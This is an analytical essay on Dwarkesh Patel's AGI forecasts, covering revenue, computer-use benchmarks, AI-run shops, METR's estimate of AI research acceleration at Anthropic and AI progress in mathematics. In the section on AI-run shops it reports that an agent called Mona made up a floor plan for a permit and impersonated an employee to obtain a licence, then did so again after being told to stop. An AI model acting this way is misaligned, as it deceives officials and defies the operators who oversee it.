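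Revenue can understate a model's ability. Skilled people earn a lot partly because they are scarce, but a model can be copied. If three labs sold equally good AGIs, they would undercut each other until the price approached the cost of running the models, and their revenue might stay far below the wages of the people the AGIs replaced. In the same essay, Patel predicts that competition between labs will stay fierce. A chip shortage would raise prices, because companies would keep bidding for computing power as long as an AI worker cost less than a person. So trillions in revenue would be strong evidence of AGI, but a lower figure isn't strong evidence against it.

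Patel also has an explanation for the gap that doesn't involve learning on the job. In office work, he says, the best people add far more value than everyone else, partly because of "O-ring" effects, in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product. People who compare a model with the median worker will therefore overestimate what it can earn. Once models match the best workers, he expects their impact to be "quite explosive". If this is right, revenue could rise very quickly when models become better experts, even if their weights stay frozen.

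### How the predictions stand

Patel wrote the December essay near the end of a sceptical year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts changed their minds in early 2026 and began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. In December, Patel summed up the evidence by saying that models were becoming more impressive at the rate the optimists predicted, but more useful only at the rate the pessimists predicted. Both claims still had support a year later. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) has segments titled "AI revenue explodes" and "AI still struggles to run a business".

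He predicted that by 2030 the models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year but wouldn't have automated all knowledge work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also forecast "hundreds of billions by 2030", so Patel, though a doubter, agreed with him on revenue. Revenue may reach that level before 2030. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, its annualised revenue alone would pass $200 billion in the second quarter of 2027, and at half that rate it would do so in early 2028. The automation prediction can't be checked yet, but Patel has more or less given it up. In November 2026 he forecast superintelligence by 2030, and he can't easily argue that companies would be slow to use it.

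Patel had expected a first product labelled continual learning in 2026 and human-level learning 5 to 10 years later, between 2031 and 2036. Researchers and start-ups worked on the problem in 2026, but in June he still called learning on the job the next big breakthrough, so he evidently didn't think any lab had made it yet. The longer forecast is hard to reconcile with superintelligence by 2030, unless an AI can be the best expert in every field while still learning a new workplace less well than an ordinary employee does.

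Patel also predicted that no lab would pull far ahead of the others. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, had said it would be "game, set, match" if one company's model learned from all its deployed copies. Patel agreed that one company would win if it solved this kind of learning completely and without warning. He expected instead that one lab would make a start, and that the others would work out how by using its product, then soon copy and slightly improve it. Earlier advantages that people had thought would compound, such as having more chat users or more synthetic data, had done little to reduce competition.

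The market leader has changed before. The Tech Portal put OpenAI's share of companies' AI use at 50% in 2023 and 25% by late 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. In November 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still close in capability. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index.

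But the group at the front may be shrinking. Patel described three big companies taking turns in the lead, with others not far behind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and three of them weren't succeeding despite the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the lead. They are still competing, so Patel's prediction holds for now. It will be properly tested when one of them has a model that improves with use, because its rivals would then have to copy the lessons from millions of jobs as well as the method.

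### Moving the goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often accuse doubters of raising the standard whenever a model meets it. Patel concedes that the accusation is often fair, but he thinks raising the standard is sometimes justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Since then, models have acquired general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which people had thought would be enough for AGI, but they still can't do most jobs. He concludes that there is more to intelligence and work than he had realised. He expects to raise the standard again in 2030, when he imagines saying that the labs have made a lot of progress on continual learning but also need "X, Y, and Z".

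When this happens, he doesn't have to change his definition of AGI as the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, because he changes his diagnosis of what the models lack instead. That makes some of his claims easier to refute than others. If models with frozen weights took over most office jobs, he would clearly have been wrong that they needed to learn at work. But if the labs made great progress on continual learning and the jobs remained, he could say that the learning was still worse than a person's or that something else was missing. He has already said that he expects something like this. His video editor test from June 2025 would at least settle whether the learning was good enough.

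The defence also depends on his view of adoption. Patel says the labs' failure to earn trillions "clearly reveals" that his old definition was too narrow. This follows only if capable models would quickly earn trillions. If Narayanan is right that companies need decades to reorganise, a model could meet the old definition and earn comparatively little for years, and Patel would keep looking for a missing ability when the companies were causing the delay. He later changed his forecast to superintelligence by 2030 because of the models' results in mathematics and the measured speed of AI research, not because of revenue, while the labs were still earning hundreds of times less than the world's knowledge workers.

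## Comparison between kinds of work: why computer use lags behind coding

In the June 2025 essay that forecast learning on the job for 2032, Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, notice what was missing, email people for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the IRS. Researchers call this computer use, meaning that a model operates ordinary software as a person would.

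Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken expected reliable computer use sooner than Patel did. Patel reports on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that they thought a user could tell an AI "Go do my taxes" by the end of 2026. The AI would search emails, Amazon orders and Slack messages, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and file the return. Douglas said in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview that he had expected agents to be a little better at computer use by that point, but he called the shortfall a "temporary lapse".

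### Why Patel bet against 2026

Patel thought feedback on computer use would come too slowly. A model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and processing images takes more computation than processing text. Running a thousand attempts in parallel doesn't remove the wait, because the developer can't adjust the weights until they finish. Still, 500 rounds of adjustment at two hours each would take only about six weeks. A lab can wait that long, so slow feedback explains a delay of months better than a delay of years.

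Patel also thought the models had too little training data, because nobody had a collection of recordings of people using computers that was comparable to the text on the internet. He quotes the start-up Mechanize, which compares the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Patel allowed that ordinary text might already teach a model a lot about how software is laid out, and that a model good at coding could build millions of toy applications to practise on. But he had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data.

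His other reason was that ideas that look simple in hindsight take years to get working. The training recipe for reasoning models sounds simple, yet about two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. Patel expected computer use to be much harder. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the labs only had to work out that recipe once, and by June 2025 they knew it worked and could try it on other tasks.

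Patel based the 2028 date on another analogy. He thought computer use was at the GPT-2 stage in June 2025, and that a model able to do a business's taxes would be its equivalent of GPT-4, which came out four years after GPT-2. That would be 2029, slightly later than his date. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, comparable to GPT-3, but no model that could handle a week-long project.

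### Checkable but hard to practise

In his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel asked why computer use had improved so much more slowly than coding and mathematics. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item on Etsy. If checkable results were enough for reinforcement learning (RL) to succeed, it should have worked about as well on computer use as it had on code.

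He concluded that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can be reset to the same starting point. This is easy in coding, but a thousand agents can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them, and every successful attempt would buy something. Models need more practice than people because they learn so little from each attempt in training.

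This comparison applies Patel's two tests to five kinds of work. He mentions mathematics only as a checkable field, so its entry in the last column follows from his definition.

| Kind of work | Can someone check the result? | Can many copies repeat the same attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes, if the project has good tests | Yes, each in its own copy of the project |
| Mathematics | Yes, for known answers and formal proofs | Yes, a problem needs nothing outside the computer |
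| Web and office tasks | Usually | Only on a copy of the website or application |
| Business strategy | After months or years, and luck affects profit | No |
| Politics | At the election, which has many causes | No |

Patel asks what practice environment could teach an AI Lyndon Johnson's political skill or Elon Musk's skill at starting a rocket company. Nobody can rerun the 1948 Senate race in Texas a thousand times, changing one speech each time to see which speeches win votes. He says RL researchers already knew about this problem and had no general method for learning in a world that keeps changing and never resets.

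His other examples show that both properties come in degrees. Anyone can check a day's profit from trading, and a developer can replay last year's prices as often as they like, but the replayed prices don't react to the model's own orders. Taxes are harder to check than Patel implies. A program can confirm that the form was filed, but a mistake in the deductions may not be found until an audit years later.

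Developers can avoid the blocking by building their own copies of Slack, Gmail and other common software, which Patel says takes a great deal of labour. For example, XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, because live sites change their layouts, block bots and keep histories that nobody can reset. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the 108 tasks, and had to fill the fake accounts with messages, receipts and records whose dates and amounts agreed. Two people then checked each task by working through it. The median task takes 1.6 hours, so the checking alone must have taken roughly 350 hours.

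The researchers also asked a language model to propose tasks. It produced unrealistic files, strings of unrelated operations, and designs with loopholes that would let an agent score points without doing the work. So in 2026 a lab couldn't hand the whole job to a model. But the researchers released their websites, and anyone can run them as often as they like. Patel expects coding models to build faithful copies of whole applications eventually, which he thinks would also be good coding practice for them. He writes that computer use "may soon be solved" this way, but that the method wouldn't work for business and politics.

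### Short tasks and long ones

The gap between computer use and coding appears when tasks get longer. On a checked version of the original OSWorld benchmark, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, close to the best SWE-bench Verified scores from before OpenAI stopped reporting them.

One OSWorld 2.0 task is very similar to Patel's tax example. The agent has to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned portal, following the instructions in a PDF. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, match it to emails and bank records, and look up employee details in an earlier report. While it is working, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents contain an inconsistency that it should ask the user about.

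The benchmark divides each task into about 27 checkpoints on average and gives the task a score *s* between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two ways of averaging these scores over *N* tasks:

partial score = 100 × (sum of all *s*) ÷ *N*

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) ÷ *N*

An agent that passed 26 of 27 checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. GPT-5.5 was about five points behind on partial credit, at 49.5%, but finished only 13% of the tasks. Partial credit measures how much work an agent would save someone who then checked and finished the job. The binary score is closer to what Patel is forecasting, because a tax return with one invoice missing is still wrong.

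Completion rates also fall sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model in the comparison finished more than 10%, and none finished any longer task. In software, by contrast, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours says the best models often complete tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, though he adds that someone who already knew the code might need only a tenth of that time. Even by that measure, the tasks would take one to two and a half hours, and computer-use agents nearly always fail at the upper end of that range.

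Claude Opus 4.8 also cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it completed. A person earning $60 an hour would cost $96 for the median task.

Later scores look much higher but are hard to compare. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross takes the 73% to mean that Sai could do about three-quarters of the tasks without help. Both figures are more likely to include partial credit, since GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% with partial credit and 13% when only fully completed tasks counted. Research groups also change the test. *RSIAgent* used 82 of the 108 tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can type commands as well as click, and its developers used the same model for the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator.

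The scores can also be too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The evaluator had rejected a good solution in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%. OSWorld 2.0's makers checked for wrongly rejected solutions, but if its evaluators rejected them as often, Claude Opus 4.8 would have finished about 29% of the tasks instead of 20.6%.

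### Is the problem visual?

Patel concedes that grindability isn't the only cause of the lag. Good pretraining data that combines text with images is much scarcer, and video fills the context window far faster than text.

Scarce visual data is probably not the main problem, because it should mostly make agents misread the screen or click in the wrong place. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents usually handled individual actions well. They failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Qian likewise found that failures of planning and checking outnumbered failures to carry out an action or find something on the screen.

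GPT-5.5's results are also evidence against the visual explanation. It spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, but finished only 13% of the tasks. Agents can increasingly avoid the screen in other ways. Starry Hope's *Vercel agent-desktop for AI Agents on Mac* describes a free tool that reads the labels Mac applications provide for blind users, so an agent can press a button by name instead of position.

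Vision still accounts for some failures. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7% of the subgoals, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, and wrong clicks were a common mistake. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below their own averages on image and video editing.

The length of the input is harder to rule out. The OSWorld 2.0 agents saw screenshots rather than video, but Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task. Assuming 1,500 tokens per screenshot, the images alone would come to about 480,000 tokens. An agent may well overlook a condition given at the start of such a long record. But an agent that had never practised two-hour office jobs might make the same mistake, so these failures fit Patel's explanation and the rival one equally well.

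### AI managers in real shops

In July 2026 Wiblin reviewed the results of several groups that had put models in charge of whole businesses or projects. He compared them with GDPval, OpenAI's test of clearly specified office tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of these tasks. By mid-2026 judges preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although AIs had replaced people as the judges.

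Vending-Bench 2 tests a longer job, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. Within a year, models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000, but by the benchmark's own estimate a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin says the models don't work out how to make the most money, as a sensible person would. Some newer models also do worse because developers have trained them not to use ruthless tactics.

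This result is awkward for Patel, because models can practise running a simulated business over and over, and its final balance is easy to check. Labs may not have trained models on it. If such training taught models to win, that would support his view of practice, but the winning strategy involves talking suppliers into nearly free stock, which wouldn't be much use in a real shop.

Andon Labs went from one AI-run vending machine at Anthropic to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). It had earlier put a machine in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the AI in charge, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

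In San Francisco, Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed unnecessarily large orders. The goods it chose included word games and books about AI, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Wiblin says the bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 after about three months, mostly because of rent.

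Mona, the agent running Andon's café in Stockholm, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also invented the floor plan for that application, ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them, and impersonated an Andon employee to get an alcohol licence. When Andon told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and food, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. It must therefore have spent about $26,000, two and a half times what it took in.

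Many new cafés run by people also lose money, and Wiblin considers it a partial success that these businesses operate at all. It's hard to tell how much of the San Francisco shop's loss is Luna's fault because, although the shop is supposed to be a controlled experiment, there is no similar shop nearby with a human manager.

The shops show what Patel means by an ungrindable task. Giving a thousand copies of Luna the same start would cost $100 million, the first round would take months, and each shop would have different neighbours and customers. A developer would learn less about which decision caused which result from all the shops than from an afternoon of a model practising coding.

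Wiblin also looked at AA-Briefcase, in which models do a month's work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganised files. Claude Fable did everything a task required only about 3% of the time. He thinks models are getting better at messy work and have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". But he says nobody can measure whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is closing, because there is no common scale for both.

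### Several causes at once

Wiblin gives other reasons for the lead in coding. Programmers are expensive, so the market for a good coding model is large, and AI companies badly want to automate their own research. They have therefore worked harder on coding than on any other skill. METR and others have observed that models improve fastest where feedback is plentiful. This is close to Patel's argument, but it doesn't distinguish being able to check a result from being able to repeat the attempt.

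Coding has nearly every advantage, including checkable results, repeatable practice, a vast supply of text and a lot of commercial effort. Mathematics has most of them, while business and politics have very few, so any one of these advantages would put the fields in roughly the same order. Web tasks are the best evidence that repeatable practice matters, because their results are checkable but the tasks are hard to repeat. However, they also involve images and many steps, which could explain the lag too. Comparing a handful of fields can show that the pattern exists, but not how much each advantage contributes.

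Video games would be a useful extra case because many are long and visual, like office work on a screen, but a developer can run thousands of identical copies. Patel reports that Ege Erdil expects AIs to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. If he is right and office agents still fail, grindability will look more important than vision in explaining why computer use lags. A more direct test would be to train a model on copies of half the common office applications and compare its progress on the two halves. If practice on the first half also helped with the second, labs would need to copy far fewer applications.

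### The two forecasts in late 2026

Douglas and Bricken's forecast is very likely to fail. The full-completion scores on OSWorld 2.0 date from June 2026, before GPT-6, so newer models probably do better. But before people could trust an agent with their taxes, it would have to go from finishing about a fifth of much shorter tasks to finishing nearly all of them, and it would have to know when to ask the user. On the six OSWorld 2.0 tasks that tested when to ask, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 52% partial credit and GPT-5.5 averaged 43%. One agent published a secret access key while uploading a project, a worrying mistake for a system that would handle bank records.

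Some evidence suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #175* reported in July that scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, had risen sharply with Claude Fable. On 24 November, though, Patel said that AIs were reaching human level only in fields with many checkable measures of progress.

Patel's 2028 forecast is still unresolved, and he has become more hopeful about computer use since he made it. Kokotajlo commented in 2025 that Patel's tax test roughly matched one of Kokotajlo's own milestones, an AI that codes better than any human, which he then expected in early 2028. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and if he is right, an AI should be able to file his taxes by then.

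A rough calculation also puts the forecast near the end of 2028. Models pass about 83% of two-minute computer tasks and fewer than a quarter of those lasting up to 45 minutes, so the calculation assumes they had a 50% chance of completing a 15-minute task in June 2026. A 40-hour week is 160 times longer, or a little over seven doublings. Wiblin says the length of software task that models can manage doubles every four months. At that rate, agents would reach a week of computer work in about 29 months, in November 2028. They would still fail half the time, and the calculation also assumes that computer use improves as fast as coding, which Patel says it hasn't done.

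## Mathematics and measured research speed: the November 2026 forecast

Any projection from past trends, like the one for computer use, assumes AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel argues that the pace is about to rise sharply because AI will take over AI research. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected them to make so much progress in a single year that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year".

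If those researchers arrive in late 2028 and the year of compressed progress starts immediately, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2029. The forecast therefore has little room for delay at the slow end of his range.

Patel says he changed his mind over about three months, while he debated the question on and off the podcast and watched AIs solve one checkable problem after another. Before he turns to mathematics, he cites METR, OpenAI and Anthropic measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research.

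### What METR measured inside Anthropic

The measurement Patel puts first comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team put in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, eleven weeks rather than the three months Patel gives. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

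METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

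METR's estimate depends a lot on which models it compares. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast it was improving then, which would make its later speed-up look bigger than it was. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

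Unreleased models raise the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October. Three new points at the end of a one-year trend can change it a lot. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

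The cause of the speedup is harder to work out than its size. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by expanding its training computation faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and says that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. The 80% is a judgement, since there is no similar company without AI to compare Anthropic with. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. They answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments.

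Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

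The public is therefore relying on testimony again, as readers of *The Scaling Era* do. METR is a more credible source than most of the book's guests because it is funded by donations and doesn't gain when investors expect fast progress. Its staff had also expected to find no substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff disagreed about the findings, and that METR warned the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

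Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic was therefore not yet claiming a sustained doubling that month, and Patel's statement that the pace had doubled rests on METR's later figure. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because 1.97 is only just below two.

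Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose interview appears in Patel's book, went further in November and said that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

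One METR researcher had reached a figure above two in July by another route. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so the value of the extra code depends on how large a part. In one simple economic model, a researcher's output is

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

where *s* is the share of research that consists of coding. If coding is a third of the work and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or exactly twice the output. If coding is a fifth, it gives only 1.5 times. Kwa tried several standard models and got more than two from all of them, but he assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. That is doubtful when a model can write long code at almost no effort to the researcher, and other people at METR disagree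 with his conclusion.

### Spending on agents and work led by Claude

Patel's second measurement is how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. The heaviest 10% of users went from using around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* adds that the median researcher was using more than $600 a day by mid-August, after using agents only sparingly at the start of the year. For every day a person worked, agents did the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. The dollar amounts are what a customer would pay for the same use, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower.

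These figures measure what goes into research, and spending can rise much faster than results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that Patel cites, warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

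In November 2026, five days after Patel's essay, OpenAI published an update under the same main title, *Research acceleration*. It puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile would use $5.75 million in a year of 250 working days. Emberson finds in Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use has recently doubled about once a month.

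The update also reports how often the agents succeed. Between March and October, the share of research tasks they finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four to eight hours. The odds of success on the longer tasks rose from about 1:7 to about 1:2. If the agents kept improving at the same rate, they would finish 90% of these tasks by early 2028, close to OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher. But a day's work that somebody else has defined is much easier than a research project, so reaching 90% wouldn't make them as good as the best human researchers.

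Success also varies by the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and adds that finished work often contains mistakes that people have to correct. A company whose agents did half of all research instantly, with people doing the rest at their old speed, would only double its pace. A tenfold speedup would require automating 90% of the work.

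OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, each is about 1.7 times as productive. That is lower than the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls, perhaps because OpenAI's question made people think about what they would lose.

The third measurement is Anthropic's index of its own research. Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But "led" means work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. METR heard from staff that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting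 people, although it saw signs that models working alone would soon contribute more.

### From mathematics to AI research

The measurements show that research has already sped up, and Patel expects it to speed up much more because of AI's progress in mathematics. In his account, a model in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though at first these looked like problems that few people had tried. About a month before the essay, one "solved a Millennium Prize problem" in 88 hours.

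The Navier–Stokes result is the least settled of these. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can break down. The claim to have solved it comes from OpenAI itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, waits at least two years after a solution's publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, so it couldn't award this prize before late 2028. OpenAI has also said that, among the hundreds of other results it released in October, those without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. Patel treats the problem as solved. If the proof were wrong, he would lose his most striking example, but the other results would still show rapid progress.

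The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that AIs can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields to explore. Patel agrees that progress has favoured problems with checkable answers, such as finding a counterexample. But he points out that AIs have solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord doubts they have.

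Patel also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so the idea of a group or a coordinate grid is worth far more to them than the answer to one puzzle about dots. An AI lab mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory, and he thinks working through a long list of conjectures would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

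This is a good answer to Ord as long as somebody supplies good conjectures. People still do that at OpenAI. Mowshowitz describes "research taste", the judgement of what is worth trying, as the limit that forecasters discuss most. An agent with poor taste could make up for it by trying more ideas, but only if each trial uses few resources.

### The transformer two years early

Patel gives the transformer as an example of an idea that AIs might have found. Sholto Douglas has a half-written essay on how someone could have invented it two years before its publication in 2017. Many researchers had already noticed that attention, which lets each word draw directly on any other, could carry information across long passages and make training easier to run in parallel. On this view, inventing the transformer mostly required combining known ideas and persisting until the combination worked. Patel thinks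 current AIs are unusually good at both because they know the neighbouring fields and don't get tired.

The history gives him some support. Researchers had added attention to translation networks by 2014, and residual connections, which let signals skip past layers, followed in 2015. The transformer kept attention and dropped the older machinery that read a sentence one word at a time. Its basic version took about 12 hours to train on eight chips, and a standard translation test showed that it worked. A tireless agent could have run hundreds of such trials. However, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, dates from 2016. An inventor in 2015 would have needed a substitute for it, so the example slightly oversimplifies the history.

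Picking a famous success also hides the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. An agent in 2015 would have had to choose among thousands of combinations without knowing that attention was the important one. The transformer's greatest advantage, that it keeps improving as developers make it bigger, would barely have shown up in a 12-hour test.

Mathematics and AI research differ most in how easily results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, however important the theorem. Checking a training recipe requires training a model, and a recipe that does better in a small run may do worse in a large one. By the standard of Patel's June essay, small experiments are "grindable" because thousands of agents can repeat them from the same starting point, but no company can afford to repeat a run large enough to produce a leading model a thousand times. The small runs in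 Patel's study with Jerry Han missed much of what better designs contribute.

### Fifty times the work

Patel expects that once AIs match the best researchers, they will work much faster than people. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, quotes Patel's calculation that today's AIs work at about 10 times human speed and never stop for nights or weekends, so each would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. A full week of 168 hours is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so working 10 times as fast gives 42 times the output, close to his figure.

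That speedup applies to thinking and writing code. An experiment that takes three days still takes three days, and OpenAI warned in September that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast it can run experiments. If a researcher spends half the week waiting for results, speeding up the other half 50-fold would only about double the week's output, unless the AIs also learned to get more from each experiment. They probably would to some extent, for example by stopping hopeless runs early, but 50-fold is an upper limit on how much faster the field would move, not an estimate.

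Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for reinforcement learning (RL) than exist now. Developers could then train models for kinds of work that are too rare to justify an environment today, which he had worried about in the June essay. Environments that depend on how real customers or voters react would still be hard to build, however cheap the engineers became.

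### A researcher that can't learn a job

In December 2025 Patel had found this route very implausible. People had been trying to work out the algorithm for general intelligence for most of a century, and he couldn't see how an automated researcher would find it without the basic learning abilities that children have. Kokotajlo had already argued under the June 2025 essay that AI would speed up research first, and that the faster research would then lead to the missing method.

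The results in mathematics are a good reason to give up the December argument. Models that can't learn a job have now solved problems that experts had worked on for decades. To find a better learning method, an agent needs to propose methods and test them. It doesn't need to learn well itself, just as a programmer doesn't need to play chess well to write a program that does.

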